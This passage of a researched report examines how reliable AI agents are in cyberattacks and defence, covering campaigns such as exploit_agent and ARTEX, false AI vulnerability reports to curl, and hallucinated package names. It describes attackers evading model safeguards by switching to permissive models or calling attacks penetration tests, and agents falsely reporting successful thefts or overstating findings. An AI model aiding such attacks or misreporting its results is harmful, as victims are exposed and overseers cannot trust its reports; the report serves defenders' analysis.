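Outsiders could not verify much of the report. It names no victims and includes no activity logs, server addresses or samples of malicious code. Full logs might have helped other attackers, but server addresses would have let other companies search their own records for the same group. The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* notes that Anthropic did not explain why it linked the group to Beijing.

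The claim of autonomy was also surprising given earlier research. According to The Record, a study that Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University scientists released earlier in 2025 found that almost none of the popular models could attack a network of several machines by themselves. The hackers' scaffold may explain the difference, but nobody outside Anthropic can test this without seeing the scaffold.

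Vineeta Sangaraju, a researcher at the security company Black Duck, accepted that the attack had happened and asked why Anthropic's safeguards had been so ineffective. She also asked which tests had shown that the model would reliably follow those safeguards, and whether anything limited its autonomy during suspicious work.

Anthropic notified the authorities and shared information with affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, so some of them may have been able to check its account privately. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that it could see only the hackers' use of Claude, but it suggested, without giving evidence, that other leading models would probably behave in similar ways.

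### Exploits that attackers can test

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described a case in which a model's fabrication apparently did not harm the attackers. Criminal groups had a script that could bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool if the attacker already had a valid password, and they planned to use it on a large scale. The script exploited a zero-day, a flaw the software's developer did not know about.

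Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the script, partly because the script contained an invented severity score. The flaw itself was real and came from a mistaken assumption in the program's logic. Google thinks that leading models are good at spotting this kind of error and that conventional scanning tools often miss it.

The false score was only a label, so it did not affect whether the exploit worked. In a report to a defender, the same fabrication could have led the security team to work on the wrong flaw first. Google believes it may have prevented the attack by discovering the script and working with the developer. If so, detection stopped the criminals before any unreliability could have.

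An agent may fail nineteen times before it writes a working exploit, but the finished exploit is an ordinary program that does much the same thing on every machine with the same flaw and settings. Once the attacker has it, the agent's variation from run to run no longer matters.

Some attackers already do this kind of testing. The North Korean group APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Other groups combined agents with deliberately vulnerable practice systems, and Google thinks they wanted to make their exploits more reliable before using them. The developers of PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that asks Google's Gemini model which buttons to press, gave the model rules intended to prevent hallucination.

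In other cases, the attacker's agent can find out whether an exploit works by trying it on the victim's system. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, recovered the record of an attacker's agent at work in May 2026. The agent ran on a DeepSeek model and, as far as Unit 42 could tell, received one instruction. It checked 84 installations of a program for building AI applications and found one that appeared vulnerable. Its attempts to break in failed because the installation lacked the settings the exploit needed, and it then classed the product as a low-value target. The attacker lost little more than computing time to the false positive.

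### Google's report on exploit_agent

As late as September 2026, Google had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). It had seen one attacker come close by using AI agents to plan and carry out a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours. The agents fixed their own technical problems during the campaign.

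Two months later, Google announced that it had found an AI agent called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. The agent watches popular web applications for security updates, compares the old and new code to work out which flaw the developer fixed, then writes an exploit and runs it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop* adds that the server held data stolen from victims and that the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Starting from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but the exploits work only against sites that have not yet installed the update.

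News outlets disagreed about how much Google had shown. Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that no human took part at any stage of the intrusion, but the sentence he quotes from Google covers only the discovery and exploitation of flaws. The server also held scripts for use after a break-in, but their presence doesn't show that an agent decided when to run them.

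NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* says that Google did not disclose how many organisations were affected or establish that an exploit written by the system led to the data theft. But in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee called the case the first Google had identified in which an attacker automated the whole process through to unauthorised access. The system may have been at an early stage, since a comment in one of its files described it as a pilot.

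Google seems to expect attackers to move beyond exploit_agent. It forecasts sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. So the obstacle Anthropic described had disappeared from one part of an attack, where the agent can immediately tell whether it has succeeded, but Google's findings do not show that agents can reliably choose what to steal or remain hidden for months.

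They also don't show how often exploit_agent fails. It may fail often, since the same report describes hundreds of non-working exploits, probably written by AI, that appeared online after one pair of updates. If exploit_agent produced similar ones, its operator would lose some computing time and the websites would record some failed requests.

Failed requests are the main drawback for attackers who use AI agents. Google found that the attack frameworks in use in late 2026 "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier as models improve.

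### ARTEX and the FBI alert

ARTEX is a free program that connects language models to a team of agents for penetration testing. Its developer released it in July 2026 and withdrew it in October after criminals began using it, but copies still circulate. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and many other organisations. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and the attackers needed little expertise, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

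South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The attackers mostly used ARTEX and stole about 8.2 million records. In separate attacks on South Korean banks, an intruder who used ARTEX alongside Claude Code exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.

ARTEX's failure rate is harder to determine because published accounts mix up attempts and successes. In October a group that Microsoft linked to China used it in an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a company that sells IT management software. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the compromise enabled access to more than 2,250 customer environments, but the FBI statement quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) refers only to "attempted authentication" against them.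 According to iAfrica, the security company Huntress identified at least 162 environments that the attackers had compromised, or about 7 percent. The true share may be higher, since Huntress probably could not see every customer.

Figures for the Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda conflict even more. iAfrica reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. Both outlets cite the security company CrowdStrike. Unless they counted different things, the group's success rate could be under 5 percent or about 70 percent, depending on which outlet is right.

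### What Check Point found in the consoles

*Inside ARTEX* (2026), by the security company Check Point, covers failed attacks as well as successful ones, which is rare. Ten ARTEX installations had such bad security settings that Check Point's researchers could read the databases. Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) describes three of the campaigns. In each, the operator set a goal and then left the agents largely alone.

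| Goal | Targets and duration | What the agents obtained | What was usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for signing iPhone apps | 10 services, about two weeks | More than 300 certificates with passwords | 3 certificates |
| Logins for a mobile game | 13 websites, about five days | More than 190,000 sets of login data | About 6,000, estimated from a sample |
| Cryptocurrency | 292 targets, four days | 230 reported security findings | No money |

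The low yields had different causes. The certificates and most of the game logins were real, but they had expired or were unsuitable for some other reason. This does not mean the agents reported false results, and a human attacker might have stolen the same credentials. Model use for the certificate campaign cost an estimated $700 to $1,500, or about $230 to $500 for each of the three usable certificates.

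In the cryptocurrency campaign, the agents sometimes falsely claimed to have stolen money because a server had replied that a request succeeded, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). ARTEMIS made much the same mistake in the university test when it treated a successful web request as a successful login. The agents in the cryptocurrency campaign exchanged 400,791 messages without further instructions from the operator and earned nothing.

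This is the best evidence that Anthropic was partly right. A person who checked the wallet after the first supposed theft would have seen that it was empty, and could have changed the plan or given up. A program could also have checked the balance, so the operator may have needed a better test more than a person. Victims can take little comfort from the false claims, because the agents found serious vulnerabilities and got into databases even though they failed to steal any money.

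### The price of trying again

Attackers who run agents at scale need cheap models. In September, Google still considered the cost of premium models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers. The certificate campaign suggests that this barrier is low for attackers who do without premium models. It processed about 36 billion tokens, at a cost that works out to 2 to 4 cents per million.

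Other attackers run their agents at someone else's expense. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign that Amazon uncovered in late 2026, in which ARTEX agents stole access keys for AI services. The agents tested each key, added the working ones to a shared pool, and used the pool for more AI use and more theft. Retries cost the attacker almost nothing, and automatic testing removes the bad keys without human effort.

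Amazon's records also show that attackers worry about what their agents might do. Operators told their agents to avoid government domains and targets in mainland China. An agent that ignored such a limit could draw police attention to its operator, so criminals also have reason to want agents that reliably obey constraints.

Safeguards may limit attackers' choice of agent more than price does. On one of the ten consoles, Claude Opus 5.5 triggered safety restrictions, and the operator switched to more permissive Chinese models. Models from the DeepSeek Flash family were the most common. The FBI attributed their popularity to their balance of ability and price, and to the lack of visible restrictions when users described an attack as a penetration test. If the restricted models are also more reliable, safeguards leave attackers with less reliable agents even when the attack goes ahead.

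### Switzerland's five cases

On 26 November 2026 the head of Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, Florian Schütz, confirmed the country's first five attacks with AI agents. Four of the attacks succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the five targets were operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity, drinking water and telecommunications. The attackers got into two of these operators but caused no major disruption.

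The attackers succeeded in four of the five reported cases, but their overall success rate could be much lower, because the victims came forward voluntarily and an organisation is much more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. If agents had attacked 200 Swiss companies and failed to get into 196, the agency could still have received these five reports. Two days earlier, the agency had written that the attackers had succeeded in every case it knew of, and it did not explain the change.

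The cases show that agents can succeed against organisations with good reason to protect themselves. It is less clear how much the agents did alone. The agency described agents that find weaknesses and carry out attacks by themselves, but it did not identify the tools used in the five cases or the people behind them.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also reported that week a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, mostly through old weaknesses such as missing passwords and badly configured systems. Italy's computer security response team said it had observed agents break into large numbers of systems within a few hours. Neither account requires an especially capable or reliable agent, since even a mediocre one can get into a system that has no password.

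### Does unreliability still hold attackers back?

How much an agent's unreliability hinders an attacker depends on how quickly the attacker can recognise a failure and how serious its consequences are. An attacker who needs only one success among many poorly protected targets, and whose agent can tell at once whether it got in, has little reason to care about the agent's failure rate. Automated exploitation, password testing and the theft of AI keys fit this description. For these attacks, the obstacle Anthropic identified had largely gone by late 2026.

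Failed attempts could still restrain such an attacker, because each one gives the defender another chance to notice, but only if the defender then acts in time. Suppose an agent's first failed attempt sets off an alert, and the agent tries again every ten minutes with a 5 percent chance of success each time. If the security team takes three hours to respond, the agent has 18 more attempts and about a 60 percent chance of getting in, assuming the attempts are independent. If the team responds in half an hour, the agent has three more attempts and a 14 percent chance. The FBI likewise said that ARTEX's traffic may trigger alerts, but that its speed leaves little time to organise a response.

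A company that inspects requests one by one may miss an attacking agent that makes thousands of them. The Hacker News reports that each of an agent's actions can look like normal traffic on its own, so defenders have to look at where requests come from, how often they arrive and in what order.

Unreliability matters more when the attacker cannot easily test a result, as with stolen documents. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced states still have an advantage in long, sophisticated operations against chosen targets. In such an operation, an agent that reports a made-up finding can waste weeks, and one that draws attention to itself can lose access that took months to gain. No published report shows an agent completing such an operation without human direction.

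### What threat reports cannot show

GTG-1002's campaign and the later attacks also used different models and scaffolds and had different goals, so their differences cannot be attributed to better reliability alone. Nobody has published the rate of false claims in the agents' results for any of these campaigns. Comparing those rates would be the obvious way to tell whether attackers' agents are becoming more reliable.

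The companies that write threat reports see only part of what attackers do. Anthropic sees conversations with Claude, but ARTEX operators can switch models mid-campaign, after which Anthropic can no longer see their activity. Google draws on its own products, its tracking of attackers, and the incidents that customers ask its Mandiant team to handle.

Much of the best evidence also comes from careless attackers. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server, Check Point read the databases of ten badly configured consoles, and the agents in Amazon's report revealed themselves by sending their records to decoy systems. Attackers who secured their servers may also have checked their agents' results more carefully. If so, these cases make attackers' agents look less reliable than the best of them are.

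The agents' own records are also an uncertain source. Amazon warned that attackers had not necessarily breached every target listed in the records. An agent that mistakes a failed theft for a successful one may log it as a success, and a researcher who relies on the log can repeat the error.

Nearly all these companies sell security products or AI models, so an alarming report may help their sales. Google published detection rules and a guide to protecting systems along with its warnings, and Anthropic recommended that security teams try AI for defence. Anthropic's admission that Claude invented results is more credible in one respect, because it reflects badly on the product, but it also makes the attack sound less threatening.

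Counts of tools and incidents can also mislead. Check Point found 1,608 live ARTEX consoles open to the internet, while the security company Censys found 1,465, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. About 650 of those sat in two blocks of identically configured servers, so there may be far fewer separate users, and some of them may be legitimate testers.

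*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that collects published accounts of attacks involving AI, listed 289 by 17 November 2026. It classed 25 as attacks that the AI ran on its own, 67 as semi-autonomous and 197 as cases where AI assisted a person. AI did at least some of the attack work in 16 percent of the 2025 cases and 45 percent of the 2026 cases. The rise could reflect more capable agents, more attackers willing to use them, or more companies looking for such attacks. Only 57 of the 289 accounts came from two or more independent publishers. An attacker whose agents failed everywhere would probably be missing from the count unless someone found the attacker's console.

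## Reports from people who must check AI findings

An attacker whose exploit fails can try another, but a program's maintainers have to check whether each reported vulnerability is real. The few people who can do this are usually the ones who fix the real vulnerabilities, so checking reports delays the fixes. After enough false reports, they may also trust the next one less or stop accepting reports.

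The most complete public record of this work comes from curl, a free program for transferring data. It has perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it, regularly publishes how many reports arrive and what happens to them.

### The end of curl's bug bounty

The curl project ran a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities. It took reports through HackerOne, a website where researchers can submit them privately. During 2025 the project received more and more reports that people had produced with a language model and apparently not checked. Maintainers, the people who look after software projects, call these reports "AI slop".

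Stenberg's weekly emails cover 27 reports from three weeks of December 2025, of which 2 (7 percent) were confirmed vulnerabilities. Six reports arrived in the week of *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, two of them clearly slop and one a real problem. Twelve arrived in the week of *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*. He confirmed none of them, and wrote that he felt he had done nothing all week except deal with them. In *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025* he counted nine, of which one was real. Some of the false reports took a substantial time to disprove, and one report ran to 736 lines.

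He could not refuse everything written with AI, because AI tools had helped find all three of the vulnerabilities that curl had waiting for publication in mid-December. He tried asking reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day.

On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and moved them from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Stenberg soon called the move a mistake and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

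### Better reports, and more of them

Reports from March onwards were much better. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that slop was no longer a problem. Between 15 and 16 percent of reports now described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before AI reports became common. Nearly all the reporters were still using AI.

The end of the bounty probably helped, since people hoping for easy money no longer had a reason to submit reports. But Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* that some slop still arrived afterwards. In an informal poll, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend. etn.se's *New problem* adds that the maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js back his account. These projects are unlikely to have all dropped a bounty at the same time, so better models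 and tools are more likely to be the main cause.

The improvement gave curl's maintainers more work. By May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day, according to Stenberg. His figures for 2026 suggest that out of 100 reports, about 15 are vulnerabilities, 43 are ordinary bugs and 42 are neither. The team has to examine all 100 to sort them. It can drop a made-up flaw once somebody has disproved it, but for a real one it also has to judge how serious the flaw is, write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code and publish a warning. The checking work per true finding, calculated in the theory section, is therefore only part of the work that reports create.

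*curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the curl project would take no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August. Stenberg later called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and went back to work they had neglected. But anyone who found a serious flaw in curl during the pause had no official way to report it, and Stenberg ignored the one report that reached his private address. When the pause ended, he knew of no harm from it, though he said it was too early to be sure.

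The risk was real because serious flaws remained. In October, curl released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities. One was the first since 2023 that the project rated "high", the second-highest of its four severity levels. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could use it to run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file. Luna Tong at Anthropic found it with OSS Scanner, the company's AI service for checking open-source software.

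From 26 October, curl asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where more people could help assess them. Stenberg attributed the change entirely to the flood of reports, which had pushed the main maintainers close to their limit, even though most reports were honest and many were correct. He accepted that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit these flaws before users had the fix.

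Because of the bad reports curl received in 2025, many users still believe that it suffers from made-up ones. Opponents of AI tell Stenberg to "ignore the slop", although he says it has been practically gone since the spring. If he had taken that advice, the high-severity flaw might have stayed in the program.

### Two AI scans of the same program

The quality of a stranger's report depends on both the model and the care of the person using it. curl has also received two scans that came more directly from Anthropic's technology, and these give a better idea of the AI's own errors.

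In May, somebody with access to Claude Mythos Preview used it to examine curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg the results, which included five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that curl's security team spent several hours on these and agreed that one was a vulnerability, which it rated low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already described.

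In November, OSS Scanner sent curl an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. Each came with a reproducer, a small program or set of steps that triggers the problem.

| | Mythos Preview, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Real vulnerabilities | 1 (20%) | 5 (11%) |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 (20%) | 36 (80%) |
| Not bugs, or wrong | 3 (60%) | 4 (9%) |
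| Check described by Stenberg | Reading the source code again | A reproducer for each finding |

In the second scan, 41 of the 45 findings pointed to something that needed fixing, compared with two of the five in the first. The reproducers probably explain part of the difference, because it is hard to write a working demonstration of a problem that isn't there. But five findings are too few for a firm comparison, and the two scans may have used different models.

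But even with the reproducers, the scanner overstated its findings. Eight in ten of them were real bugs that curl did not consider vulnerabilities, about twice the share in ordinary reports that year. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too readily labeled bugs as vulnerabilities. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability. AI tools often find problems caused by odd combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use, and curl now treats more of these as ordinary bugs.

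The repair proposed in one of the 45 findings would have replaced correct code with code that contained the vulnerability the finding described. A maintainer noticed, but an agent with permission to apply its own repairs might have made curl less secure while reporting that it had fixed the vulnerability.

The May scan also reported about twenty bugs that the model had not classified as vulnerabilities, and almost none were false positives. So in both scans the AI was much better at finding faulty code than at judging whether the fault mattered for security. A human engineer's week-long review had a similarly low yield. In *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, Stenberg writes that an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, listed 22 issues of varying severity, one of which curl was then treating as a confirmed vulnerability.

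### Hundreds of exploits for two PHP flaws

A false report about a well-maintained program can usually wait a few days, but false information about an emergency is harder to set aside. Defenders found this in October 2026, when the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs millions of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws. The flaws let an attacker take over a web server without logging in, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider disconnecting any system they could not fix at once.

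AI contributed to both the discovery and the confusion that followed. The flaws had been in PHP for decades. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company Wiz as saying that leading AI models had made it much easier to turn the flaws into a working attack.

Details of the PHP flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. A researcher published what he claimed were two proofs of concept, but iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026) could not confirm that they worked. Hundreds more appeared after the fixes came out on 21 October, and Google described them in its November report, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, security specialists had to verify or discard them while also looking for signs of real attacks.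 Help Net Security says none of the hundreds worked, whereas Otto writes that most did not. If Otto is right, specialists could not safely have discarded them all.

Google did not say how long the checks took. If there were 300 proofs of concept and each took 20 minutes to check, one team would have needed 100 hours, while it also had servers to repair. Other teams may well have been doing the same checks.

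A program can do some of this work by running each proof of concept against an unpatched copy of PHP. If the attack succeeds, the proof of concept is real, but if it fails, the proof of concept may be fake or may need a different setup. The PHP developers considered the risk highest for servers that run PHP inside the Apache web server through the mod_php module (*News Archive*, 2026). It is dangerous for an administrator to conclude that his server is safe because a broken exploit did nothing to it.

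The first confirmed attack was hard to pick out for the same reason. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that security companies had recorded many attempts but no successes until the researcher Adel Karimi's decoy servers caught a working attack on Apache with mod_php. Karimi had to analyse the recorded traffic to establish that the attackers had read data from the server's memory and used it to run a command.

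### Packages that do not exist

False output can also reach people who never receive a security report. The code that models write for programmers often relies on packages, ready-made components that anyone can download from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Sometimes a model recommends a package that does not exist. Since anyone can register an unused name, an attacker can ask models common programming questions, note the nonexistent packages they recommend and publish malicious code under those names. A programmer who then follows the same advice installs the attacker's code. If an agent installs packages by itself, no one has a chance to question an unfamiliar name first.

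An attacker can get software downloaded by publishing it under a package name that models invent. The security researcher Bar Lanyado tested this with an empty, harmless package called huggingface-cli, a name models had repeatedly invented, and reported more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) is the best-known measurement of the problem. The researchers had 16 models produce 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and compared the recommended packages with the registries' lists. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7 percent were for packages that did not exist. Commercial models averaged about 5 percent and openly available ones 22 percent. The method would miss invented names that somebody had already registered, so the true rates could be slightly higher.

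An attacker who registers an invented package name benefits only if a model invents it again. The researchers therefore took 500 prompts that had led to invented packages and ran each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43 percent reappeared in all ten runs and 39 percent never did. Consistency helps the attacker here, because a name that a model invents every time is worth registering, even though consistency usually makes an agent safer.

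Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are a historical baseline. More recently, Sonatype, a company that sells tools for managing software components, measured a related error. It asked GPT-5 to recommend upgrades for almost 37,000 components, and in about 28 percent of cases the model recommended a version that did not exist. This is less dangerous than inventing a package, because normally only a package's owner can publish a new version of it, so the installation will usually fail. The figure is also weak evidence about agents that can check the registry before they answer.

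A program can check in a fraction of a second whether a package exists, but the check stops working once an attacker has registered the name, because the package then exists. An organisation is better protected if it lets agents install only approved packages, or blocks new packages that have no history of use.

### Findings that come with a test

The US defence research agency DARPA relied on automated checks to reject false findings in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. To score for a vulnerability, a system had to submit an input that triggered it. The organisers ran the program on that input while monitoring software checked for forbidden behaviour, such as using memory that the program had already released. A repair had to stop the input from causing harm and still let the program pass its ordinary tests. Teams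 lost points for inaccurate submissions.

In the final in August 2025, seven systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws, or 77 percent, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted and produced repairs for 11. Tasks cost about $152 on average. The 77 percent is the systems' combined detection rate. It does not measure how many of their reports were correct or how many flaws a user could expect one system to find. The organisers could reject a false claim without asking an expert to read it, which curl's maintainers could not do in 2025.

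In 2026, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search for software flaws. The model ran each program to test for suspected flaws and wrote a report with a proof of concept. Another instance then filtered out unimportant findings, and professional testers checked the rest before anyone sent them to maintainers. In April, Anthropic reported that these testers had reviewed 198 findings. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 percent of cases and were within one level in 98 percent.

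A larger set of results followed in May. Reviewers, mostly from independent security companies, had by then examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6 percent) to be real and the other 9.4 percent to be false positives. They confirmed only 1,094 (62.4 percent) as high or critical, so another 28 percent were real but overstated. Overstated findings were three times as common as false ones, and curl later saw much the same pattern with OSS Scanner.

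Nine real findings out of ten is far better than the two out of five that the curl project got from the same model. The extra checks probably account for some of the difference, and five findings could easily be unrepresentative. The base-rate problem described earlier is another likely reason, since curl is one of the most thoroughly examined programs in the world and has few flaws left to find. A company whose code is already in good condition may therefore get lower precision than the 90 percent Anthropic reported.

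### What a machine cannot test

A test can show what a program does, but it cannot always show whether that behaviour is a flaw. The three false positives in curl's first Mythos scan concerned behaviour that the developers had documented. Running curl would have confirmed the model's description of what it did, but the behaviour was intended.

Flaws in business rules are the clearest case of findings that an agent can demonstrate but may not be able to judge. Suppose an agent reports that a clerk can approve a payment she entered herself. The agent can prove this by entering and approving a payment in a test copy of the system. In a large company this is probably a serious weakness that invites fraud. In a firm with two employees it may be deliberate, because on some days nobody else is in the office. Neither case involves a crash or forbidden use of memory, and the agent may not have seen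 the policy that would distinguish them. The same applies to whether a hospital's night staff should be able to open every patient's record, or whether a customer may use two discounts at once.

Organisations can write some of these rules in a form that a program can check, such as "no one may approve a payment that they entered". An agent's claim that someone has broken such a rule is then as easy to verify as a crash. This works only for rules that somebody has thought to write. The most valuable findings are often about situations that nobody foresaw, and a person who knows what the system is for still has to check those.

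A test also has to check the right thing. ARTEMIS's triage step let a false login through. A repair can stop an attack and pass every existing test by removing a feature that no test covers. A reproducer can't help with a flaw that the agent failed to report. The May scan of curl found no memory errors, but the high-severity flaw that curl repaired in October was a memory error. If it was already in the code in May, the model missed it.

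## Surveys and interviews with security teams

Most security teams that use AI agents let them gather and summarise evidence but leave the decisions to people. Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud, and Oliver Rochford, co-founder of Aunoo AI, reached this conclusion in a March 2026 study. They drew on more than 30 vendor briefings, practitioners' comments on Reddit and Discord, and interviews with people who run AI tools in working security operations centres (SOCs), according to Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven’t reached*.

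Much of the other evidence comes from surveys that security vendors paid for, usually vendors with an AI product to sell. The answers show what people say they do and what worries them, but not how often their agents are right.

### What teams let agents do

The teams that Chuvakin and Rochford describe used agents to draft reports, summarise investigations and enrich alerts with context such as who owns the affected machine. Many teams were stuck in what the two call "pilot purgatory". A trial goes well enough for the team to use the product on a small scale, but people still make the decisions and the agent never moves on to riskier work.

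Chase Theodos, a threat detection engineer at C3 Integrated Solutions, said that vendors demonstrate their products on complete data and attacks that follow a straight path, whereas many real incidents are ambiguous and some of the data is missing. He thinks it is risky to let current tools disable accounts, isolate machines or change policies, because the tools cannot reliably tell an attack from legitimate but unusual activity. Several teams said that a general-purpose model with access to their internal documents did better than vendors' products that lacked this context.

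Some organisations had gone further. A large European company automated the sorting of phishing reports within weeks and had to reorganise its security team. The only security practitioner at an American conservation charity replaced a human-run monitoring service with an AI platform that cost about half as much and produced deeper investigations.

The study did not use a random sample, and people who complain on Reddit may be unusually dissatisfied. Chuvakin's employer also sells security software. But penetration testers divide the work in much the same way. *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026), from the testing software company Pentest-Tools.com, reports on an online survey of 158 practitioners who already used AI tools, conducted over two days in June. About 74 percent used AI to scan for vulnerabilities and 69 percent to write reports, but only 37 percent used it to exploit those vulnerabilities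 and 25 percent for work after a break-in.

### Why adoption figures disagree

The research firm Gartner estimated that 1 to 5 percent of the market had adopted AI SOC agents in 2025. In a 2026 survey by Dropzone AI, which sells such agents, 39 percent of respondents said they used AI for autonomous investigations, according to ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*. ITPro does not give the number of respondents or the wording of the question.

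Adoption probably grew between the two dates. SC Media's *Guide helps organizations evaluate AI in security operations centers* (2026) reports that in 2026 Gartner moved AI SOC agents from the first stage of its "hype cycle" to the Peak of Inflated Expectations. But for growth alone to explain the difference, adoption would have to have risen nearly eightfold in about a year, even from the top of Gartner's range.

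Definitions probably explain more of the difference. Gartner counted one kind of product, while Dropzone's respondents decided for themselves what "autonomous" meant. Brett Candon, a vice president at Dropzone, told ITPro that most AI in British and European SOCs still depended on people asking it questions. Some of the 39 percent may therefore have been describing an assistant, unless SOCs elsewhere were very different.

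The samples also differ, because Gartner estimated adoption across the whole market, whereas people who answer a survey about AI may be more interested in it than most. Two other surveys asked broader questions and got higher figures. The Ponemon Institute surveyed 649 IT and security practitioners in North America for Crogl, an AI company, according to CIO Dive (2026). TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports that survey's figure for AI in SOCs. Darktrace, also a vendor, surveyed more than 1,500 people for *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), which gives the highest figure.

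| Figure from | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2025 | AI SOC agents, across the market | 1–5% |
| Dropzone AI, 2026 | AI used for autonomous investigations | 39% |
| Ponemon for Crogl, 2026 | AI of any kind deployed in the SOC, among organisations that have one | 57% |
| Darktrace, 2026 | Generative AI somewhere in the security tools | 77% |

Darktrace suspects that some respondents misidentified the kind of AI they had. Teams may also use a tool without relying on it. Practitioners told Chuvakin and Rochford that teams switched on AI features to evaluate them, then ignored or worked around them when an incident occurred. None of the four figures measures how many teams let an agent's verdict take effect without review.

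### How much checking the findings need

Of the 158 practitioners in the Pentest-Tools.com survey, 147 had used AI to generate findings, and 87.8 percent of those had come across findings that needed significant manual validation. Among the 147, 61.2 percent reported that between 5 and 25 percent of findings needed it, and 26.5 percent reported that more than a quarter did.

One respondent had a much worse experience. An AI tool produced 300 findings, and the respondent spent two days triaging them and classed 250 as junk. At eight hours a day, that is 3.2 minutes per finding. At most 50 findings were real, so precision was at most 17 percent. Dividing 3.2 minutes by that precision, as in the theory section, gives at least 19 minutes of checking per real finding. If every finding took equally long, at least 16 of those minutes were spent on junk.

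The respondent complained of doing more manual work than before buying the tool, even though 19 minutes per real vulnerability sounds quick. Some of the 50 real findings may have been trivial, and more work probably followed, since three minutes per finding is rarely enough to test an exploit. Many of the invalid findings must also have been easy to reject, because they included duplicates and invented CVE numbers (the catalogue numbers of publicly known vulnerabilities), which anyone can look up. If each of the 300 findings had needed a 30-minute test, the work would have taken 150 hours, or three hours per real finding.

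Only 20.3 percent of practitioners said they had a way to handle more than 500 AI-generated candidate findings from a single test, while 38.6 percent said that volume would strain their team and 29.7 percent called it unmanageable. Among teams that ran fewer than five tests a month, 4 percent had a way to handle it. Pentest-Tools.com sells products that promise verified findings, so it benefits if buyers worry about unverified ones.

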